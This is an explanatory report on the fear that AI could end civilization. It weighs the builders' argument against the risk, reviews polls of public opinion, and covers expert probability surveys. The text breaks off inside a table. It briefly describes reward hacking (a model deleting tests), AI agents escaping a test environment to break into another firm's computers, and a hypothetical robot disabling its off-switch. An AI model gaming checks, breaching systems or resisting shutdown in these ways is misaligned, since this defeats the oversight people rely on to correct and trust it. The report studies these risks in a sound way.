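# The fear that AI will end human civilization, and the reply that people build AI for good ends

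## What do people fear, and what is the builders' argument?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which would otherwise take human thought, such as writing, programming, planning or recognising a face. For decades, the worry that it might destroy the people who made it was confined to novels, films and a small circle of scientists. By 2026, pollsters were asking about it, heads of government were arguing over it, and some of the researchers building the most capable systems said they shared it. A common reply is that people make AI, want it to do good, and would not build or release something that kills everyone, themselves included.

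### What would count as a catastrophe

The term *AI catastrophe* covers three outcomes that AI might cause. Extinction means no people are left. In a collapse of civilization, many people may survive, but the systems that feed, power and govern large societies fail permanently. Lasting disempowerment can leave everyone alive, perhaps even comfortable, but with no say over the future and no way to regain it. Chimpanzees in a well-run reserve are in roughly this position, since they can eat and raise their young but have no say in whether the reserve stays open.

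These outcomes should be considered separately because an argument against one may not apply to another. Someone who doubts that software could hunt down the last family on a remote island has a reason to doubt extinction, but that doesn't give them a reason to doubt disempowerment. The definition also excludes many things that people reasonably dislike about AI. Mass unemployment, widespread fake news or an accident that killed thousands would be terrible, but none would count as an AI catastrophe unless it led to one of the outcomes above.

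AI could end civilization in several ways. One is *misuse*, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm and the system does what that person wants. For example, a member of a doomsday cult might ask a system how to make a virus deadlier, get competent help, and release the virus.

*Loss of control* is harm from an AI system that acts against its builders' intentions and that nobody can stop or correct. According to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), something similar happened on a small scale in July 2026, when AI systems belonging to the company OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. That attack was over within days, but people fear one that nobody can end.

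*Structural risk* is harm that results from many separate choices, none of which was meant to cause it. Suppose a bank hands its lending decisions to AI because a rival did so and prospered. An army does the same with its logistics and then its targeting, and a ministry does the same with drafting its rules. Each step saves money or time. Decades later, no person understands the whole system well enough to overrule it, even though nobody decided that people should give up control.

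### How builders make a frontier model

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. *Builders* are the companies and researchers who design, train and release these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Unlike programmers of ordinary software, builders do not write the model's behaviour, and much of the dispute depends on this difference.

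In an ordinary program, a programmer writes a rule such as "if the balance is below zero, refuse the payment", and anyone who wonders why a payment failed can find that rule in the code. A language model is instead a collection of numbers, often hundreds of billions or more, that together turn an input into a prediction. The numbers start out random, so the predictions are worthless at first.

The first stage is pretraining, in which builders feed the model massive amounts of text, images and computer code. For text, the model learns to predict what comes next. It assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a passage, and a training program checks the probability *p* it gave to the fragment that actually followed. The penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The program then adjusts all the model's numbers slightly in the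 direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of fragments. Predicting text well requires grammar, facts, arithmetic, and knowledge of how a programmer repairs a bug or how a con man talks. Whatever improves prediction tends to end up in the model's numbers, whether or not anybody wanted it there.

After pretraining, a model continues texts but does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. So builders train it further by reward, a method called reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts at a task, and each attempt gets a score. The score may come from people who compare answers, a second model that imitates those people's judgments, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training then makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math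 Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Will DePue, a former colleague of a pretraining researcher at OpenAI, compared that researcher's job to building a brain, which someone else then trains in how to behave.

Builders therefore choose the data and the scores, and the behaviour comes out of the process. They can test a model and train it again, but they cannot look up the reason for an action in the way a programmer looks up a line of code. (Researchers have tools for examining the numbers inside a model, and these give partial answers.)

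*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its builders and users intend, and a system that pursues something else is *misaligned*. One form of misalignment is *reward hacking*, where a system scores well in training or testing without doing what the builders wanted the score to reflect. For example, a model asked to make a failing program pass its tests might delete the tests.

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a computer, without a person approving each step. The systems that broke into Hugging Face were agents. A chatbot asked about train times answers and stops, while an agent told to book the trip searches, compares prices, fills in forms and pays, and tries another site if one rejects the card. The model writes out an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new input.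 This repeats until the task is done.

### How the fear reached the public

The worry is much older than these methods. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), raised it in his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He wrote that a machine that can learn and decide resembles the genie of the old stories and will "in no way be obliged to make such decisions as we should have made". In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker treats this as an early warning about alignment. But he also quotes Wiener's remark that a machine's danger to society comes "from what man makes of it", so both camps can cite Wiener in support.

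For more than half a century after that, the subject stayed with specialists and enthusiasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to a wider readership. The title refers to an AI far more capable than any person, and Bostrom asked what would happen to people if somebody built one.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Its many signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who had shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for the work behind modern AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, which was odd for chief executives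 because the statement listed their own product with nuclear war. According to the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*, executives from Microsoft and Google signed too, but Meta's did not.

The sentence gave no probability or date for extinction and did not explain how it would happen. These omissions were probably deliberate. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble explaining that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the signatories hoped to open up discussion. A short text is easier to agree on, so a signature on it is weaker evidence of what the signatory thought would happen.

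The fear became a mass subject three years later, through someone almost nobody had heard of. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 9 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had more than 115 million views by the time Mills (2026) interviewed him for *Scoop* the same day.

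Others had left AI companies with similar warnings. Coxon's may have drawn more attention partly because of money. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, so he could say that he gained nothing by talking up its importance, though he still held shares in OpenAI. The timing also helped, because his warning followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents.

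Coxon's claim is narrower than the headlines. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reported that he told CNN current models pose no risk of extinction, though at worst they might hack into something and damage infrastructure. He fears a later system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. He did not accuse his colleagues of wishing harm. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected the pressure to race to make companies cut corners. If he is right, the danger comes from people who want good outcomes. By his account, Anthropic's staff fully understand the stakes and continue because they believe that nobody else would act responsibly.

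Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and added his own estimate. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and within days the heads of rival companies were talking about slowing down. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Hindustan Times reported that other critics saw the resignation as part of a coordinated campaign for regulation that would suit the biggest companies.

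### The reply, in the words of the people who make it

The reply, which this report calls the *builders' argument*, is that AI will not end civilization, because the people who make it choose good outcomes. The argument has no canonical text. Its best-known versions come from a psychologist, a computer scientist and an investor, who give rather different reasons for it.

Pinker was responding to stories in which a powerful AI is given a harmless goal and pursues it so literally that it causes disaster, for example by turning everything in reach, including people, into paper clips. He calls such stories self-refuting. They require humans clever enough to design a machine that knows everything and can do anything, but "so idiotic that they would give it control of the universe without testing". They also require a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains but unable to understand what its owners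 meant. Pinker considers weighing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker intends to be part of intelligence, not separate features that engineers might forget to add.

Pinker's joke about idiots rests on the historical claim that rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He credits governments and engineers, who studied the accident figures and changed rules and designs accordingly. He expects people to develop AI the same way, in small steps, testing it before use and constantly adjusting it afterward. He advises against building an all-powerful, malevolent computer that nobody could tamper with.

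Yann LeCun made the same argument later in 2019. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was then chief AI scientist at Facebook (now Meta). He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*, and a public debate followed on Facebook. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected that a robot whose only aim was to fetch coffee would still have a reason to disable anyone who might switch it off. LeCun replied that this would matter only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to design superintelligent machines were also "ridiculously stupid to the point of giving it moronic objectives with no safeguards". He agreed that a car without brakes would kill people, but asked why anyone would leave out the brakes.

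He also listed fallbacks. Builders could write safeguards into the machine's objective from the start, and add more if it behaved badly in ways they had not foreseen. If that failed, they could attack the hardware or use a second, specialised machine against the first. He expected mistakes, as with early jetliners that lost their wings, but he thought existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such".

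By June 2023, two weeks after the one-sentence statement, LeCun had a shorter version. At a press event in Paris, which Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reported, he pointed out that an AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and went on: "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". Asking how to make human-level AI safe, he said, was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview, he took the comparison further. Nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet, skipped the tests, put a thousand people aboard and hoped for the best. Airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering. (The magazine's editors added a note that this trial and error had cost thousands of passengers their lives.)

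LeCun thought the language models of the day were an "off-ramp" on the road to real machine intelligence, and he was not defending them. The safe system he had in mind would have hard-wired objectives, so it could not produce an output that violated them. He compared choosing those objectives to drafting laws for people. This design differs from that of a model whose behavior comes from training by reward.

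In "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay his firm a16z published in June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen describes AI as mathematics and code, "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". He considers it a category error to imagine that AI might decide to kill us, since it is not alive, has no goals, and will no more come to life than a toaster will. His argument relies less on good intentions than Pinker's or LeCun's, because he treats AI as a tool that has no wants of its own and needs only an owner. He also observed that the builders who had just signed the extinction statement were still building and funding AI, so one should "watch their actions, not their words".

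### The argument as six premises

Put together and spelled out, the argument needs six premises. Each has the task of blocking at least one of the routes to catastrophe.

| Premise | Route it must block | What happens if it is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Builders want good outcomes. | Misuse, by the builders themselves | A company or a faction inside it turns its own system against everyone else. |
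| 2. Builders can make a system do what they want. | Loss of control | The system pursues something that nobody asked for. |
| 3. Builders would find dangerous faults before these do lasting harm. | Loss of control; misuse, where the fault is a weak safeguard | The fault comes to light when it is too late to undo the damage. |
| 4. Builders would withhold an unsafe system. | Loss of control; misuse | Builders know of the danger and go ahead. |
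| 5. Other people who can use AI would not turn it to catastrophe. | Misuse, by everyone else | A customer, a thief or a government makes a weapon of an obedient system. |
| 6. If each choice is good, the total is good. | Structural risk | Sensible decisions add up to a result that nobody wanted. |

Most of this is explicit in the texts, and the fifth premise is there too, though less prominently. When TIME asked LeCun about the danger of giving AI models away, he compared stories of AI-made cyberattacks and pathogens to the plots of James Bond villains. He asked whether society as a whole can be trusted to use a technology in an overwhelmingly positive way, and cited the printing press as a technology whose benefits had been worth the abuses.

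The argument's defenders mostly leave the sixth premise unstated. Pinker comes closest to stating it when he claims that a society can bend technology to human purposes if its laws, norms and institutions let information flow back to decision-makers. The argument needs some such claim because we cannot infer what all the builders' choices produce together from what each builder chooses.

The builders' argument offers two defences against loss of control. Either builders can make the system do what they want (premise 2), or, where that fails, they notice the fault in time (premise 3) and hold the system back (premise 4). So a critic who shows only that alignment sometimes fails has not refuted the argument. But the second defence fails if the builders miss the fault, however willing they are to hold the system back, or if they notice it and the company releases the system anyway.

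The same fallback gives some protection against misuse. A builder who discovers that a model would teach a novice to make a pathogen can decide not to release it, and the novice's intentions then matter less. This does not work for a model that other people already have. The sixth premise has no fallback, because the other five could all be true while the structural route remained possible.

How often the premises must hold depends on how strong the conclusion is. The claim that AI *will not* end civilization requires the defences to work for every dangerous system that any builder makes. The weaker claim that catastrophe is unlikely allows occasional failures, provided that the world can absorb them and learn from them. The comparison with aircraft supports the weaker kind of argument, since early jets did crash and engineers learned from the crashes. The third premise is therefore limited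 to *lasting* harm, which allows for accidents, even deadly ones, as long as people can still correct their causes.

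## How many people fear it, and what do the polls measure?

Depending on the poll, between 27 and 73 percent of Americans fear that AI could wipe out humanity. These two figures come from polls only four months apart. Opinion may have shifted in that time, but much of the gap comes from how pollsters worded the question and which answers they counted.

The lowest figure comes from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The Argument, an American magazine, polled registered voters before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and before Coxon resigned. The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published three weeks after his resignation. Three other polls fall in between. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a poll that YouGov, a British polling firm, ran for Yahoo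 News. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers one that the London firm Public First ran for Politico. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers one by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

| Poll | Date and sample | Question, in substance | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yahoo News/YouGov, in SmarterArticles | October 2025; 1,770 US adults | How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
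| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June 2026; 3,008 registered US voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First, in The Express Tribune | 13 to 15 September 2026; 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate (17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 73% concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) |
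| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | 9 to 13 October 2026; 2,545 US adults | How high is the risk that the growth of AI leads to human extinction? | 33% high |

### Why the figures differ so much

Suppose a woman thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill everyone. If a pollster asks whether this is likely, she should say no. If the pollster asks how big the risk is, she will probably call it at least moderate, because people judge a risk by how bad the outcome would be as well as how probable it is. If the pollster asks whether she is concerned, she will almost certainly say yes. She would therefore be left out of The Argument's 27 percent but counted in Politico's 63 percent and Quinnipiac's 73 percent, even though her opinion was the same each time.

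The totals also depend on whether the pollster counts milder answers. Politico's figure falls to 37 percent without the people who saw only a moderate risk, and Quinnipiac's falls to 38 percent without those who were only somewhat concerned. In the ABC poll, 33 percent saw a high risk. So three pollsters, using different wording within about a month of each other, found similar shares of people giving a strong answer. The best estimate is probably that a third of Americans, or slightly more, took the danger very seriously in the autumn of 2026.

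"Likely" doesn't have a fixed meaning either. Yahoo's 53 percent is about twice The Argument's 27 percent, although both pollsters asked what was likely. Yahoo's figure includes people who answered "somewhat likely", which some may choose for anything they consider a real possibility. Destroying humanity is also a vaguer idea than extinction, and could cover a collapse with many survivors. Yahoo asked more than half a year earlier, and registered voters differ from adults in general. It's hard to tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

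YouGov tested its own wording in April 2023, after feedback on social media and in the press. In its first poll, of 20,810 adults, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". But they had just answered a question about pausing AI development that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have primed them to worry. YouGov then asked 1,000 other people without that lead-in, listed AI alongside eight other threats, and let them answer that AI could not possibly end the human race. Again 46 percent were concerned, and only 10 percent chose "impossible". In the same poll, 44 percent thought AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity, so asking about likelihood rather than concern makes much less difference when "somewhat" counts as a yes.

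Some of the other answers are hard to take literally. A quarter of Americans thought an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 62 percent thought the same of an act of God. Only 43 percent were concerned about the human race ending for any reason, compared with 46 percent who were concerned about AI ending it and 66 percent who were concerned about nuclear weapons. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone who worries that AI will end the human race is worried that the human race will end. YouGov attributes the inconsistency to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more believable than the general case that includes it.

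Naming a danger may inflate answers about AI in the same way. YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 Americans a list of feelings about advances in AI, and 47 percent picked "concerned". Six months later, 73 percent of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll said they were concerned about AI and human survival. The summer's incidents may explain some of the difference, but it is also easier to agree with a worry an interviewer has just described than to pick it from a list.

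### Who has become more afraid since 2023

Most polls about AI measure opinion at a single point in time, and Our World in Data warns that comparable figures over a long period are rare. YouGov's question about the end of the human race is one of the few that allow a comparison. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026 the figures were 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives. YouGov used the same wording both times, so wording can't explain why concern rose 19 points among liberals but barely changed among conservatives.

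Attitudes towards AI in general followed the same pattern. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults, in which 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That was up from 37 percent in 2021 but no higher than in 2023. Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows that over the last three years concern rose from 46 to 56 percent among Democrats and fell from 59 to 49 percent among Republicans. Concern changed most among liberal Democrats, rising from 45 to 63 percent.

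The political gap looks wider on some questions than on others. In the ABC poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Politico found a smaller gap: 70 percent of Kamala Harris voters and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. Landymore (2026) notes in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that the 17 percent who thought destruction almost certain were evenly split between the two camps. A study by Clearer Thinking found that politics had no significant effect on people's overall concern about AI.

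President Trump has called the warnings about AI a hoax, which may have kept some Republicans calm. That can't be the whole explanation, because Pew found the parties' positions reversed in June, before the public argument of September. People's views of the messengers may matter too. Engagious (2026), a consultancy that tests political messages, tried the argument that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had issued warnings. Liberals found it fairly convincing and conservatives did not. If that holds more widely, people's survey answers about extinction partly reflect whom they trust.

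### Outside the United States

Public First asked the same questions on the same three days in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany, with more than 2,000 adults in each country. In each of these countries and the United States, between 55 and 65 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, and between 22 and 33 percent saw a very low risk or none, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* reports that Germans and Spaniards were clearly less worried than the rest. In France, 62.3 percent saw at least a moderate risk, nearly the same share as in the United States. But 17 percent of Americans thought destruction almost certain, compared with an average of 12 percent across the six countries.

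A Russian poll from November 2026 asked about losing control of AI, which people can fear without expecting extinction. The polling group Russian Field and the science site Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online whether such fears were justified or exaggerated. *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (Komsomolskaya Pravda, 2026) reports that 18 percent called them definitely justified and 41 percent rather justified, a total of 59 percent, although the article's text gives the total as over 60. Another 31 percent called them exaggerated. A majority called the fears justified even though this wording let doubters call them exaggerated, which a question about how concerned they are does not.

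The age pattern in Russia is the reverse of the American one. Among Russians, 68 percent of those over 60 thought the fears justified, compared with 49 percent of those under 30. When YouGov asked Americans about extinction in 2023, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 or more. Concern was also higher among Americans who often used AI tools (63 percent) than among those who never did (37 percent), so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain fear there. The Russian figures make it risky to generalise from the American results to young people or AI users everywhere.

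### What people fear, and how much it matters to them

When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity (misuse) and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm (loss of control). The question didn't specify which humans, so somebody who chose the first answer might have been thinking of a terrorist, a foreign army or an AI company. It also didn't offer structural risk, where nobody intends the harm, as an answer. Because people had to choose between the two, the 33 percent leaves out anyone who worried about agents but worried more about misuse. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

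This ordering matters for the builders' argument because its best-known defenders focus mostly on machines that disobey. The public worries more that other people will use AI to cause a catastrophe, which the argument's fifth premise denies. YouGov asked 2,177 Americans in early 2026 whom they trusted to use technology responsibly. Ninety percent trusted themselves at least somewhat, but only 57 percent trusted individual people, 28 percent foreign governments and 22 percent politicians. The question was about technology in general, but people are unlikely to be more trusting about AI.

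Extinction also came last among the dangers in the ABC poll. In that poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65 percent of many jobs disappearing, 62 percent of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 54 percent of growing inequality, and 33 percent of extinction. Losing the ability to make decisions is the closest of these to lasting disempowerment, and nearly twice as many people saw a high risk of it as of extinction. Some of them may only have meant that they would forget how to do everyday tasks, such as writing a letter, without help.

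Only 6 percent of voters in The Argument's poll named AI among their two most important issues. About 2 percent thought extinction likely and named AI, while 25 percent thought extinction likely but did not. So roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction named AI, hardly more than the rate among all voters. Rounding makes this calculation imprecise, but expecting AI to kill everyone seems to have made almost no difference to whether voters considered AI a top issue.

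Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. The timescale may also matter, since a catastrophe centuries away gives people little reason to vote differently this year. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 51 percent thought the human race at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years, but only 18 percent thought so for the next ten years. Others may feel powerless. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* when a reporter asked him about AI, and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He named losing his job as his main worry.

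### What they want done

Theusch's interview accompanied a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago. The poll found that 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same about promoting innovation. In the ABC poll, two-thirds of respondents, including 54 percent of Republicans, said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

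Support for stopping altogether is smaller and depends on the alternatives. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing development because AI is already good enough and continuing for the sake of large benefits, 48 percent chose the pause and 31 percent chose to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 percent wanted to stop building powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would probably accept a slower pace if given that option.

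Europeans and Canadians answered Politico's question much as Americans did. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* puts support for a pause between 45 percent in Germany and 51 percent in Britain. About 53 percent of Britons and Canadians told Public First that it would be acceptable for their country to fall behind in exchange for safer AI. In France, 42.6 percent were willing to fall behind, while 40.2 percent wanted to keep up even if this meant taking risks.

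People can support regulating AI without fearing extinction, so support for regulation doesn't measure that fear. Engagious found in its first round of tests that people backed six different policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Someone who has never thought about extinction can want a company to be able to switch off its system, or want a say over the data centre it plans to build nearby.

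### Do people trust the builders?

The first premise of the builders' argument is that the people who make AI want good outcomes. Much of the public is unwilling to take that on trust. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none, while 3 percent had a lot. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers trust in businesses in general, most of which use AI without building it. It found that 27 percent trusted them a lot or somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025 after two years of increases. The drop was steepest among adults under 30, from 30 to 20 percent.

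About half of the Americans in Politico's poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while another 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. The split in France was nearly the same. These answers are compatible with widespread distrust, because people can believe that AI leaders are sincere and still not trust them.

None of these pollsters asked whether the builders want good outcomes, so we can't conclude that most people reject the first premise. Some of the distrust may be about the builders' competence or the pressure on them to make money, both of which belong under later premises. The public also has no special knowledge of what a few hundred executives and researchers intend.

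### Can a poll measure the danger itself?

One unusual survey shows how easily people's answers about extinction change. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, California. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35, raising objections collected from colleagues, and the audience had the last 13. Kestin and Soares polled the audience anonymously before and after the event, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). They asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies proceed "largely unimpeded".

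Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 answered both times. Their median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent, which overstates the change because people chose from bands such as 40–60 and 60–80 percent, and the median moved up by one band. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. People new to the subject moved most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

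The audience was not representative of the public. People who spend an evening on a talk with that title are likely to be worried already, and 93 percent of them agreed beforehand with the Center for AI Safety's sentence that extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a national YouGov poll in 2023, 70 percent of voters agreed with it, and a year later only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates did. AI researchers asked a similar question about probability in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, minutes after giving it and without a comparison group. Some people may have raised their estimates out of politeness, though the anonymity should have limited that.

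Still, if an hour's discussion can move most newcomers in the same direction, a national poll partly records which arguments people have heard lately. Averaging many guesses works well for the weight of an ox at a fair, because everyone can see the ox and their mistakes tend to cancel out. But few members of the public have examined a frontier model, and millions of them read the same resignation post in the same week, so their mistakes could easily all point the same way, and even a very large sample may not correct them. Irtafax says the six-country results reflect public fears and are not a scientific estimate of the danger. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* likewise warns against treating majority opinion as a proxy for reality on this question. For the same reason, the fact that only 6 percent rank AI as a top issue is not evidence that AI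 is safe.

Public opinion can affect how dangerous AI is, even though it isn't evidence of the danger. The fourth premise is that builders would withhold an unsafe system, and a company under pressure from its rivals is more likely to do so if the law requires it. Since 86 percent of Americans favour independent safety standards, a politician could propose such a law with little risk of losing votes. But as long as so few of them consider AI a priority, politicians can also safely ignore the subject.

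## What probabilities do experts give, and what are they worth?

In large surveys, the typical AI researcher puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something comparably severe and permanent, at 5 or 10 percent. People who work on AI safety mostly give higher figures, and one researcher who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind puts it at about 50 percent. These estimates show that serious worry is common among people who know the technology well. They are much weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because there are no past cases to count and the answers change with the wording of the question.

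### What AI researchers say

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. She explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team wrote in 2023 to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes this as the largest survey of its kind. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about extinction. The most general version, which 1,321 people answered, asked how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares, who adapted the question for their Harvard audience, give the median answer as 5 percent and the mean as 16.2 percent.

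Both figures can come from the same answers because a few very high answers raise the mean without affecting the median. Suppose nine researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 35 and 70 percent. The median is the middle answer, 5 percent. The answers total 144, so the mean is 144 ÷ 9 = 16 percent, and the three highest answers account for 125 of the 144 points. If the highest answer were 40 instead of 70, the mean would fall below 13 percent and the median would stay at 5.

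The median is a typical researcher's estimate. The mean is the probability you would reach if you had no idea which of the nine to trust and weighted them equally. So people can quote the median of 5 percent to play down the danger or the mean of 16 percent to play it up, and either way they report the survey accurately.

Grace's team repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10 percent of the people invited responded, and the analysis covers 1,580 researchers. On the general question, the median was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. Campaigners who cite a median of 10 percent are quoting the latest edition correctly, though the answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

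The mean rose by only two points in a year, so the doubling of the median doesn't mean that researchers' fear doubled. Many people answer such questions in round numbers like 5 and 10, so a small change of opinion can make the median jump. In the made-up example, if the person who said 5 percent changes her answer to 10, the median doubles while the mean rises only from 16 to 16.6. Something similar probably happened in the real survey. Across all three versions of the question, only 51 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or more, so the median would have been lower if a few of them had been slightly less worried.

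The range of answers matters more than either average. A quarter of the respondents said 1 percent or less, and a quarter said 25 percent or more. The commentator Richard Hanania argues in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that outsiders can usually trust experts who agree, but that these experts agree on nothing. He is right that they don't agree on a number, but about three-quarters of them gave at least 1 percent, which is a lot for an outcome this bad.

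In their other answers, researchers worried more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself, as did the Americans in Quinnipiac's poll. Portfolio reports that 83 percent saw substantial or extreme cause for concern over the next thirty years about AI making false information easier to spread. Around 70 percent said the same about dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 46 percent about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

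Some researchers expect a lot of good from AI and still take the danger seriously. In a 2025 Pew survey that Portfolio cites, 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of American adults. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a small October 2026 survey of 103 researchers. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, but 64 percent thought it at least somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

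Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent, answering an open question, named existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss) as their main concern. This is compatible with a median answer of 10 percent when researchers are asked for a probability, because the study asked for a priority instead. A researcher who sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in forty years may still write "fraud", because fraud is happening now. AI Impacts also criticises a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which is probably the same study, because only 4 percent of the people invited responded.

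### What other groups say

Other surveys cover different outcomes and periods. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks. They also cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and skilled forecasters to estimate such risks and debate them. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk polled attendees.

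| Who answered | What might happen | By when | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
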